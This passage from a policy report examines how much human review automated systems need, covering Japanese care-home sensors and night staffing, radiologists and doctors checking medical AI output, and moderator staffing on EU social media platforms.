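The three homes had no comparison group. Staff may have spent more time on direct care because they had gained experience, because they knew they were being studied, or because the residents had become frailer. They filled in a form with 24 activities for every ten minutes of the shift, which is hard to do accurately on a busy day. The later measurement also left out assistants' work other than direct care. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving chores to assistants, which a home can do without buying sensors.

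Staff also judged the residents' mood, reporting that 61% smiled more or showed similar changes in expression, up from 16% the year before. The residents may have been happier, but the staff who rated them had also carried out the reorganisation.

Six other homes, which began in fiscal 2024, had a similar result. Direct care rose from 233.8 to 251.1 minutes per eight hours, with about 90 staff taking part each time. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but the six homes had no comparison group either. A five-day study will also include few emergencies, if any, so it can't show whether more residents come to harm when staff are busier.

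### Fewer people at night

The ministry has also relaxed staffing rules for nights, when workers have fewer colleagues to call on. It did so in 2021 for special nursing homes with sensors and in 2024 for many health facilities. A health facility with more than 40 residents normally needs at least two workers at night. If it has sensors for all residents and headsets for all night staff, and completes a three-month trial, it needs only 1.6 on average, with at least one always present. Over a ten-hour night, that could mean two workers for six hours and one for the other four.

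Lowering the average from two workers to 1.6 cuts staffing by one-fifth, but the risk is concentrated in the hours when one person is alone. If residents need help three times an hour, for ten minutes each time, a single worker is busy half the time, so half of the calls come while she is with somebody else. With two workers, the Erlang C formula from the section on staffing gives a 10% chance that both are busy.

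The ministry's main evidence for sensors at night is a fiscal 2025 trial at ten facilities. It compared the total time spent on direct care, rounds and walking per ten-hour night before and after the facilities introduced cameras or vital-sign sensors together with headsets.

| Kind of home | Fall in direct care and rounds | Staff per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 102.3 minutes | 12 to 14 |
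| Health facilities | 68.6 minutes | 5 to 7 |
| Dementia group homes | 59.9 minutes | 38 to 44 |

The fall of 102.3 minutes is much larger than in earlier trials. The average fall was about 23 minutes, or 9%, across 141 facilities that the ministry studied between fiscal 2020 and 2025. Yet when the ministry opened discussion of the next rules in August 2026, it used the figure of about 100 minutes, which came from little more than a dozen staff.

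Counting less direct care at night as a benefit is odd, because homes that apply for the 0.9 exception have to show more direct care. Some of the lost care was probably unnecessary, since staff said they no longer woke residents for no reason. But the total excludes time spent checking the monitor, so if a worker walked 40 minutes less and watched the screen for 40 minutes more, the trial would record a saving of 40 minutes.

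Staff said they used the time for planning activities, committee work and paperwork. They can drop most of these when an alert comes, so staff on the reorganised night shift may be easier to reach than one would expect from the daytime figures.

### What homes did with their sensors

The 2025 survey provides a comparison between ordinary use and the trials. It asked 2,705 facilities using monitoring devices what they had changed at night, and allowed multiple answers.

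| Change at night | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| Visit rooms according to the resident's condition instead of on regular rounds | 40.4% |
| Make rounds less often | 35.8% |
| Limit rounds to certain residents or areas | 20.8% |
| Have fewer staff on duty | 3.3% |
| No change to rounds | 25.0% |

Homes have mostly used sensors to make fewer rounds rather than to cut night staff. About eleven facilities made rounds less often for every one that cut night staff. This is reassuring for residents because the staff who made those rounds are still there to answer alerts.

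On a separate question, 20.0% of the facilities said they made no regular rounds and instead visited residents individually, for example when a sensor reacted. If a sensor in one of these homes fails unnoticed, staff may not look in on the resident until the next scheduled care. Under the rules for the 0.9 exception, homes are to check their devices regularly and consider regular rounds for residents at particular risk, but most of the 2,705 facilities are not under that exception.

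The percentages probably overstate how much the average home has changed. The ministry supplemented its random sample with facilities that claim technology-related premiums, and these make up more than half of the 2,705 facilities. Managers also answered for their whole facility, so their answers may miss a night worker who doesn't trust the sensors and still opens every door.

### When robots add work

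For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent months in a care home in Kanagawa, near Tokyo. The home was trying out a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a humanoid robot that led exercises. Wright concluded that the robots added to the staff's work. Staff had to fetch the machines, set them up, clean them and watch residents who were using them. They soon stopped using the lifting robot because it took too long to wheel from room to room.

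The ministry's survey supports him on lifting aids. Of 903 facilities that had acquired one, 18.7% no longer used it. But only 1.8% of those with monitoring devices had stopped using them, and 90.8% of current users used them almost every day. Staff don't have to push a bed sensor down a corridor as they do a lifting aid, but they do have to answer its alerts and rule out false alarms, which is work that is harder to see.

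Robots don't seem to have put care workers out of work. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had adopted robots, most often for monitoring. Homes with robots might be better run, so the researchers used differences in prefectures' subsidy plans to estimate the effect of the robots. They found that robots made it easier to retain staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

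This suggests that technology could help a home keep the people it needs for oversight. However, the survey counted workers, not their hours, so a home could have more part-time staff and no more oversight capacity. The method also depends on the assumption that subsidy plans affected staffing only through robots. Eggleston and colleagues show that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it. Sensors in 2017 were also simpler than today's, and far fewer homes had them.

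### Staffing and the quality of care

The number of residents per worker would matter less if fewer staff could provide equally good care. A Stanford study, *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, used surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes from 2020, 2022 and 2024. Homes with more full-time-equivalent care staff per resident reported fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying in one position for too long. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for residents' care needs and, in a further analysis, for staff turnover. They found no link between staffing and the use of restraints.

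One additional full-time worker was associated with 2.74 fewer ulcers (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.89). The unit appears to be one more worker per resident, which would be an enormous increase. The 0.9 exception reduces staffing by only 0.033 workers per resident. If the relationship is linear, this would mean about 0.1 more ulcers per home, too few for any one home to notice during a three-month trial.

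The study can't prove that staffing prevents ulcers, since well-staffed homes may be better in other ways. Ulcer rates also measure routine care, so a home with automatic turning beds might prevent ulcers with fewer staff and still be slow to reach a resident who has fallen.

### Targets up to 2040

The government wants each care worker to look after more residents. Its June 2025 plan sets targets for changing staffing in the three kinds of home from the 2023 level: 1.3% by 2026, 8.1% by 2029 and 33.2% by 2040. The table shows what these targets would mean if residents per worker rose by the same percentage everywhere.

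| Kind of home | 2023 | 2026 | 2029 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 2.0 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Health facilities | 2.2 | 2.23 | 2.38 | 2.93 |
| Specified facilities | 2.6 | 2.63 | 2.81 | 3.46 |

By 2040 the average specified facility would have 3.46 residents per worker, above the maximum of 3.33 that the exception now permits. The government would have to loosen the standard again or get more of the change from the other two kinds of home, which have no such exception yet. A separate strategy, from May 2026, aims for 700,000 AI robots in care by 2040.

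The Digital Agency's public *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings* covers staffing ratios, technology premiums and device adoption. It doesn't cover alerts or response times, so the government could reach its staffing target without knowing whether residents wait longer for help.

### Proposals to ease the tests

In February 2026 the regulatory reform council proposed making the exception easier to obtain. Its best argument is about the rule that direct care must take up a larger share of working time. A home that buys a special shower or a bed that turns residents automatically may fail this test because the equipment reduces the direct care that staff need to give. The council asked the ministry to run trials of these devices until fiscal 2029 and, if the results support it, to change the rule by the first half of 2030.

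The council also wants a simpler time study, with a decision in fiscal 2026. Homes complain that recording 24 activities every ten minutes is too much work, and a shorter form might well be more accurate. But the council's example has only three categories (direct care, indirect care and "other"), and "other" would combine slack time with breaks. That form would have hidden the fall in slack time in the three homes from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes. A separate category for slack time would barely lengthen the form and would keep the figure that matters most in an emergency.

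### The 2027 revision

Japan revises its care fees and the related staffing rules every three years, with the next revision due in fiscal 2027. At the subcommittee's March 2026 meeting, the representative of Rengo, Japan's largest trade union confederation, supported more technology but said that too few homes had used the exception for anyone to judge it. He said that staff were worried about having fewer colleagues and that shifts had become hard to arrange. A member who spoke about nursing care asked the ministry to examine all 27 homes and include such worries in its report.

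The operators' associations mainly asked for money. The association of special nursing homes wanted the time saved to be spent on better care and staff training, and warned against using technology merely to cut labour costs. In September another operators' group reported that about half of the special nursing homes it had surveyed were running at a loss, according to Fukushi Shimbun, a welfare newspaper. The group asked for a new premium between the existing ones of 10 and 100 units. The ministry's draft principles for the revision, also from September, put pay and rising prices first and include productivity as a way to improve services.

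In March, the representative of an association of people with dementia and their families asked what residents gained from all this. An official replied that less burdened staff could spend more time on care and training. She said the ministry had always said so and asked how it had assessed the quality of care, which he promised to explain on another occasion.

On 20 November, the finance ministry's advisory council noted that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and productivity or wages, Fukushi Shimbun reports. The council attributes this to homes buying the devices without reducing their staff, because they would lose certain premiums if they did. It wants to lower the premiums for staffing and ease the conditions for claiming them, while maintaining the quality of care.

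The survey fits this explanation, since so few homes had cut night staff. But the lack of a link could also mean that the devices save less labour than the government expects. In that case, lower premiums would pressure homes to cut staff whose work the devices can't do. The council's proposal is safe only if its explanation is right, and so far the evidence comes mainly from small trials without comparison groups.

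Japanese group homes for people with dementia now generally need one night worker in each unit of up to nine residents. On 26 November, as part of a package covering several services, the health ministry proposed letting one worker cover two units under certain conditions, for example if the units are next to each other on the same floor. Some subcommittee members objected, according to 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も*. The change was still a proposal at the end of November. If adopted, it could leave one person alone at night with as many as 18 people with dementia, some of whom may get up and wander at the same time.

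## Checking the output of medical AI

Doctors who check the output of medical AI can rarely tell right away whether it is correct, whereas a care worker who gets an alert from a bed sensor can walk to the room and look. If software circles a spot on a mammogram and the radiologist dismisses it, she may not find out for two years whether it was cancer.

What a proper check involves depends on what the software produces.

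| Review work | What a proper check requires | The error that is easiest to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an image beside AI marks | Examining the whole image, not just the marked spots | A tumour without a mark |
| Editing a note or reply drafted by AI | Comparing the text with the consultation or the patient's record | Something important that the draft leaves out |
| Approving a recommendation | Working through the case, including facts the software didn't have | A plausible conclusion that is wrong |

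Radiologists typically read a screening mammogram in less than a minute, while a drafted note can take several minutes to check. Checking a recommendation properly can take as long as deciding the case from scratch.

### The shortage of radiologists

The United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The shortfall ranges from 16% in south-east Scotland to 50% in the north of Scotland, and the college expects the UK figure to reach 40% by 2030. The college represents radiologists and estimates the country's need itself, but every department answered the census.

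The number of radiologists is rising, as the number of Japanese care workers did until 2023. Over the past five years, the number of radiologists grew by 3.9% a year while the number of complex scans grew by 5.9%, so the number of radiologists per complex scan fell by about 1.9% a year. In 2024–25, that ratio fell by more than 4%.

Ageing both increases demand and reduces staffing, since older people need more scans and more than a fifth of the consultants are expected to retire by 2030. Money also limits staffing. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze. The health service also spent £362 million on outside reporting, overtime schemes and temporary staff, which the college says would have paid for more than 3,000 consultants.

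The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work comes from Sweden, the EU country with the most radiologists per person. Sweden has 270 per million people, compared with an EU average of 127 and a low of 51 in Bulgaria, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*.

### One reader instead of two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace one of the two readings for most women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group,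 software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the number of readers:

- With a score from 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it. This applied to 7.2% of the women.
- If the score was in the top 1%, the radiologists were also supposed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

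Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas but hid these marks until the radiologist switched them on at the end of her own reading. This order encouraged her to search the whole image first.

The AI therefore replaced a second opinion for more than nine in ten women, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

| Result | AI-supported group | Control group |
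|---|---|---|
| Women included | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening, so they include tumours the readers missed. The table's counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

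The final analysis, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, estimated that the interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse by this measure, but it doesn't show that it was better. AI-supported reading did detect 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI.

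The radiologists were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk group except the obvious false alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the group, so they were not just following the software.

The radiologists were also experienced. Of the 16, 11 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, so a clinic with less experienced radiologists or a different AI product or machine might get different results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, points out that the trial also did not measure whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths or leads to unnecessary treatment. Still, few other attempts to save reviewers' time have been tested as carefully.

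### How many hours the AI saves

A 44% reduction in readings would ease the shortage less than the figure suggests, because each reading is short. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) used timings from more than 400,000 readings in Norway's screening programme. After they excluded readings of more than ten minutes as probable interruptions, the median was 25 seconds and the mean 41 seconds.

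The 48,444 readings that MASAI saved would have taken about 550 hours at 41 seconds each. Hovda and colleagues assume that a radiologist has 1,260 hours a year for such work, so a trial with more than 50,000 women in the AI group saved less than half of one radiologist's working year. Even at a minute per reading, it would have saved only about two-thirds of a working year.

Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the two readers with AI in every case would save 3.3 working years annually across Norway. The country's breast centres have about 71 full-time radiologist positions, so this is 4.5% of their work. Much of the radiologists' other work, such as examining patients with symptoms, is slower.

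The saving also depends on how many women the centres recall, because each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens. If AI raised that to about 4.9%, the extra recalls would use up the saving. In MASAI, the AI group had only 83 more recalls, which would offset about 83 of the 550 hours saved, and 76 more detected cancers.

British radiologists have so far noticed little reduction in their workload. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 58% of departments use AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. These figures are managers' impressions, and some departments had only just installed their systems. One radiologist wrote that AI slowed down their reports on strokes, because it was often wrong and the report then had to explain why. MASAI's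 count of readings leaves out this extra time, since a reading counts as one whether it takes 20 seconds or three minutes.

### When the AI is wrong

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI may show automation bias and accept a wrong suggestion that she would have rejected on her own. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, after seeing a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

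Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the groups performed almost equally well, so a manager who looked only at those cases might conclude that a beginner could do the job. The groups differed when the suggestion was wrong and the radiologist was the only safeguard, but even the very experienced group then got more than half of the ratings wrong.

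The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in practice. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in real systems, and no patient could be harmed. But a reader who sees a wrong suggestion only once a month may trust the software more than the volunteers did.

A newer experiment tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Seeing no mark from the AI seems to have reassured them. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

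These experiments are consistent with MASAI. The trial's radiologists could see the risk scores, so any cancers they missed because of automation bias are reflected in its results. The gain from correct scores and marks outweighed the loss from wrong ones, at least with that software and those radiologists. A hospital that uses a less accurate system, or shows the marks before the radiologist has looked at the images, can't assume the same net gain.

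### Editing a note

An AI scribe is software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the medical note. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before it enters the patient's record. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, studied 248 such notes at a hospital in Melbourne. They did not time the doctors but estimated each step from word counts and typical reading and typing speeds. Per note, this comes to:

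| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| The software drafts the note | 10 seconds |
| The doctor reads it | 45 seconds |
| The doctor adds and deletes text | 1 minute 35 seconds |
| Total with AI | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Typing the whole note by hand | 4 minutes 12 seconds |

The 45-second figure is based on the doctor reading the draft once, at an average adult's reading speed. To check the draft, she also has to remember what the patient said or look it up in the transcript. If checking takes two and a half minutes instead of 45 seconds, the AI saves no time. The company that makes the scribe supplied it for the study and is listed among the researchers' affiliations.

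Much of the doctors' editing restored information the software had left out. Of their 872 additions, 722 concerned information already in the transcript. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, and a doctor who sees five more patients before checking the note may have forgotten the missing detail.

Invented statements are rarer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a test of almost 13,000 sentences, in which 1.47% had no basis in the source. Of these, 44% could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, if each note had 20 sentences and the errors were independent, about one note in eight would contain a serious invention. The doctor would have to find one such sentence among well over a hundred, a task similar to the searches for rare targets in which Wolfe's volunteers did badly.

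Careful review works, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI draft, longer than the Melbourne estimate for typing a whole note. The notes in the simulation may have been longer, but a hospital that budgets 45 seconds for review is taking a risk.

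*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated Across Care* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of editing times, taken from the logs of a scribe used in Sweden. When clinicians edited a note, the median time between their first and last change was 93 seconds, and it did not fall significantly as they gained experience. But the researchers left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians may have used unchanged, corrected later in another system or thrown away.

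A clinician who read a good draft carefully and one who didn't read it look the same in the log, because neither changed anything. The scribe makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a note, and managers can monitor how often staff edit. The wait prevents instant approval, but a clinician can spend it on something else.

Clinicians in the Swedish survey estimated that documentation took 29% less time per note than before. The survey covered only committed users, and some of the researchers worked for the vendor. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice, from Voice Dictation to Operating* reports that in a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. That is about 3% of the working day.

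Results from emergency departments conflict. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that AI saved 73 seconds per patient, or 28%. But *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload, Efficiency* compared notes the same clinicians wrote with and without AI and found no significant difference in active editing time. Hospitals should want doctors to save time only by typing less, but a shorter total can also mean that they checked less.

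### Replying to patients

Many patients now write to their doctors through online portals, and some hospitals use AI to draft the replies. A doctor checking a draft has to read the patient's message, look up the relevant parts of the record and decide whether the advice is safe. She would have to do the same to write the reply herself, so the AI mainly saves typing.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used activity logs to show that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages were never answered. Staff who opened the drafts for those messages spent time reviewing text that nobody needed. The health system could reduce this work by drafting replies only on request.

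*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used and that the time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt less burdened. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from nothing, even if it takes as long.

Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI drafts with what doctors wrote in 146,000 conversations. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that doctors may have to edit more. However, comparing texts doesn't measure editing time, and a doctor might accept a draft that differs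 from what she would have written.

Doctors also send AI drafts they should have corrected. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct each error adequately, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one faulty reply.

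The doctors knew the patients were fictitious, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they may also have had fewer interruptions than on a normal working day. With so few participants, the exact miss rate is uncertain, but it would have to be far lower than the study found before a hospital could rely on a single doctor's approval to catch such errors.

### Approving a recommendation

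When an AI marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can inspect it in seconds, but there is no similarly quick way to check a recommended diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If so, a doctor who checks properly saves little time. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why doctors struggle to use good advice and to reject bad advice.

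In one trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access could have gotten better answers from the model but often didn't, which is relevant to whether a person should approve every decision.

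In another trial, 44 doctors received AI advice on six cases. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained serious errors, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the kind of training that the AI Act expects of reviewers did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without the course.

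People may mislead doctors as easily as AI does. In a further experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it came from AI. If a hospital assigns a second doctor to check the first, the second should therefore reach her own conclusion before seeing her colleague's.

Even a doctor who checks each recommendation carefully may not notice that a system performs badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently tested it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Each clinician had seen only a few of the alerts and had no list of the missed cases. To find such problems, staff have to compare the model's output with patients' outcomes,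 which takes time on top of reviewing individual cases.

The Cigna dispute, described earlier, concerns approvals that took almost no time. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials at once took ten seconds. To check whether a test was medically necessary, a doctor would have to open the patient's file and compare it with the insurer's criteria, which nobody can do in the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported as the average.

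Cigna replied that the tool only matches diagnosis codes with procedure codes and doesn't use AI. The company also said it applies the tool after treatment, so no patient goes without care. Patients can still be left with the bill, though. If the rule is that simple, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could describe the denials as automated and have its doctors handle the appeals. If the cases do need medical judgment, the doctors who signed the denials didn't provide it.

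### Review time that nobody recorded

To staff this work, a manager needs to know how long review takes, but some studies of AI monitoring don't record it. For the heart-monitor clinic described earlier, the estimate ranged from six to 38 people a day, depending on what counted as review.

Bis, Gościńska-Bis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, followed 76 patients in Poland for 30 days after they left hospital. Algorithms screened the patients' heart recordings, and four surgeons and two cardiologists took part in reviewing the data every day, including weekends. The programme led to 494 remote consultations, and almost every patient completed it. The researchers did not record how long the reviews and consultations took.

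It is hard to say whether another hospital would have enough specialist time to run the programme. The programme monitored each patient for an average of 29.4 days, or about 2,230 patient-days in total. At five minutes per patient per day, the daily review would have taken a specialist about 186 hours, or two and a half hours per patient. At 15 minutes, it would have taken about 558 hours, or more than seven hours per patient. Neither estimate includes consultations.

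For the study's 35 patients with a handheld heart monitor, staff at an outside centre checked every recording, including those that the algorithm had labelled normal. They found no missed case of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Skipping the normal recordings could save labour, but these patients had only 16 episodes, which is too few to show that skipping them is safe. An algorithm that missed one episode in ten would still have about an 18% chance of catching all 16.

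### How reviewers could lose their skill

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). In an earlier randomised trial, AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use.

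Budzyń's team studied how well doctors did colonoscopies without AI after their centres had introduced it. The four Polish centres still did some colonoscopies unassisted, and the team compared 648 of these from the three months after the introduction with 795 colonoscopies from the three months before. The 19 doctors were all experienced, but their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

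The result is disputed because the study only compared two periods. Sánchez noted that the patients or the season could account for the difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795, and tired doctors may have found less.

If Osmani is right, the study is evidence of overload rather than lost skill, and the centres need more doctors or fewer appointments. If the doctors did lose skill, they need regular practice without AI. The study can't separate the two explanations, and three months is too short to show whether a loss would last. The result is an early warning that should be tested more rigorously, for example by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI.

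A lasting loss of skill would leave fewer doctors able to check the software's output well. The four centres would still employ 19 doctors, but a doctor who overlooks more growths on her own is also less likely to notice the ones that the software misses. She would keep the same licence and job title, so a count of qualified staff would not reveal the problem.

Fewer readings also mean less practice. If a screening programme cuts its readings by 44%, as in MASAI, a radiologist who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year will read about 2,800. The programme could keep her at 5,000 by assigning the readings to fewer radiologists, but each retirement would then remove a larger share of its reviewers.

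Trainees are a bigger concern, because they may never learn to work without AI. In Dratsch's experiment, the least experienced readers accepted wrong suggestions most often. Specialist training in radiology takes about five and a half to six years in the United Kingdom, so doctors who start now will replace consultants who retire in the early 2030s. In the Royal College of Radiologists census, four-fifths of heads of department said staff shortages were already harming training.

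Hospitals can protect these skills if they give up some of the time that AI saves. If a screening programme had two radiologists read one mammogram in ten without AI, it would still reduce its readings by about 40%, compared with 44% if it used AI for every mammogram. The unaided readings would give staff practice and let the programme measure how well each radiologist performs without AI, which Sánchez proposes as a safety check. Without such a measure, a hospital may discover that its doctors have lost skills only when the software fails and they have to work without it.

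## Content moderation and its published staffing figures

The largest social media platforms in the EU have to report how many moderators they have and in which languages. Moderators decide whether posts break the law or the platform's rules. Software now makes most of these decisions by itself, and the platforms also report how many. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many reviewers there are per decision, which is impossible in most other sectors. Hospitals, for example, rarely publish how many people check their software's output.

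### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes what can happen to a post on Facebook in the EU.

| Stage | What happens | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Software compares the post with known violations and estimates how likely it is to break a rule | Staff test new software before launch, and their past decisions train it |
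| Automated removal | Software removes the post or shows it to fewer users | Usually nobody looks at the post first |
| Human review | Software or a user's report sends the post to a moderator | The moderator decides |
| Internal complaint | The author, or a user who reported the post, asks for another review | Qualified staff must supervise the decision |
| Outside appeal | The user goes to a certified dispute body or a court | People outside the company decide, but a dispute body's ruling isn't binding |

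Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding ads and Marketplace listings, and it removed 81% of them automatically. People at the company might never look at an automatically removed post unless its author complains or an auditor samples it.

Official notices of illegal content get more human attention. Facebook has a person review every notice except duplicates. YouTube handles 57% of its notices automatically, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. Most of YouTube's notices concern copyright, and software can often check these by matching files.

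### Why the numbers are public

The Digital Services Act sets extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42 requires them to report their moderation staff for each of the EU's 24 official languages, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. Since July 2025 they have had to use a standard template, and a moderator counts towards a language only if their skills in it are at least upper-intermediate.

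The Act requires platforms to publish the number of moderation staff but sets no minimum, so a platform can halve its staff but must disclose the lower number. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that the Act has no specific rules on moderation resources, although platforms must enforce their own rules diligently and handle complaints effectively.

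### TikTok's ratio

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, October 2024). TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024) gives the numbers of users and removals for the same period. The later figures come from the trade publication Social Media Today.

| Period | Moderators | Monthly users | Users per moderator | Removals |
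|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | 150 million | 23,600 | Over 22 million |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 48,400 | About 112 million |
| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 50,600 | About 104 million |

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 27,800 items per moderator, but software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. People reviewed the other 6.1 million or so before removal, which is 1,640 per moderator.

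A full-time employee works about 105 days in half a year after holidays and sickness, so 1,640 removals come to about 16 a day. Removing 16 videos or comments doesn't take a whole shift, so moderators must spend most of their time on work that this figure doesn't include.

Removals per moderator also appear to have risen eightfold in two years, from about 3,500 to 27,800, probably mostly because of a change in counting. TikTok's removals jumped from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to 112 million in the second, when the total included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Users per moderator, a cruder measure of workload but one more comparable over time, roughly doubled.

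### The work behind the missing hours

TikTok's removal figures don't include posts that moderators review and leave up, or posts that TikTok keeps online but shows to fewer people. Showing a post to fewer people is TikTok's most common response to a violation.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. TikTok's report lists 258.7 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database lists 169.2 million. TikTok's software and staff together took 70,400 such actions per moderator by the report's count and 46,000 by the database's, compared with 30,500 removals per moderator. The difference between the two sources is larger than most staffing changes an outsider might want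 to measure.

Complaints probably take up more of the missing time. The Danish centre reports that TikTok received 2.5 million complaints a month in late 2025. That is about 4,100 per moderator over the half-year, more than twice the number of removals that a person reviewed first. The complaints would take each moderator 205 hours at three minutes each, or 68 hours at one minute each. The higher figure is about a third of the time available if she spends six hours a day on cases. However, the platforms' reports don't show whether a person or software examines each complaint, so the real figure could be much lower.

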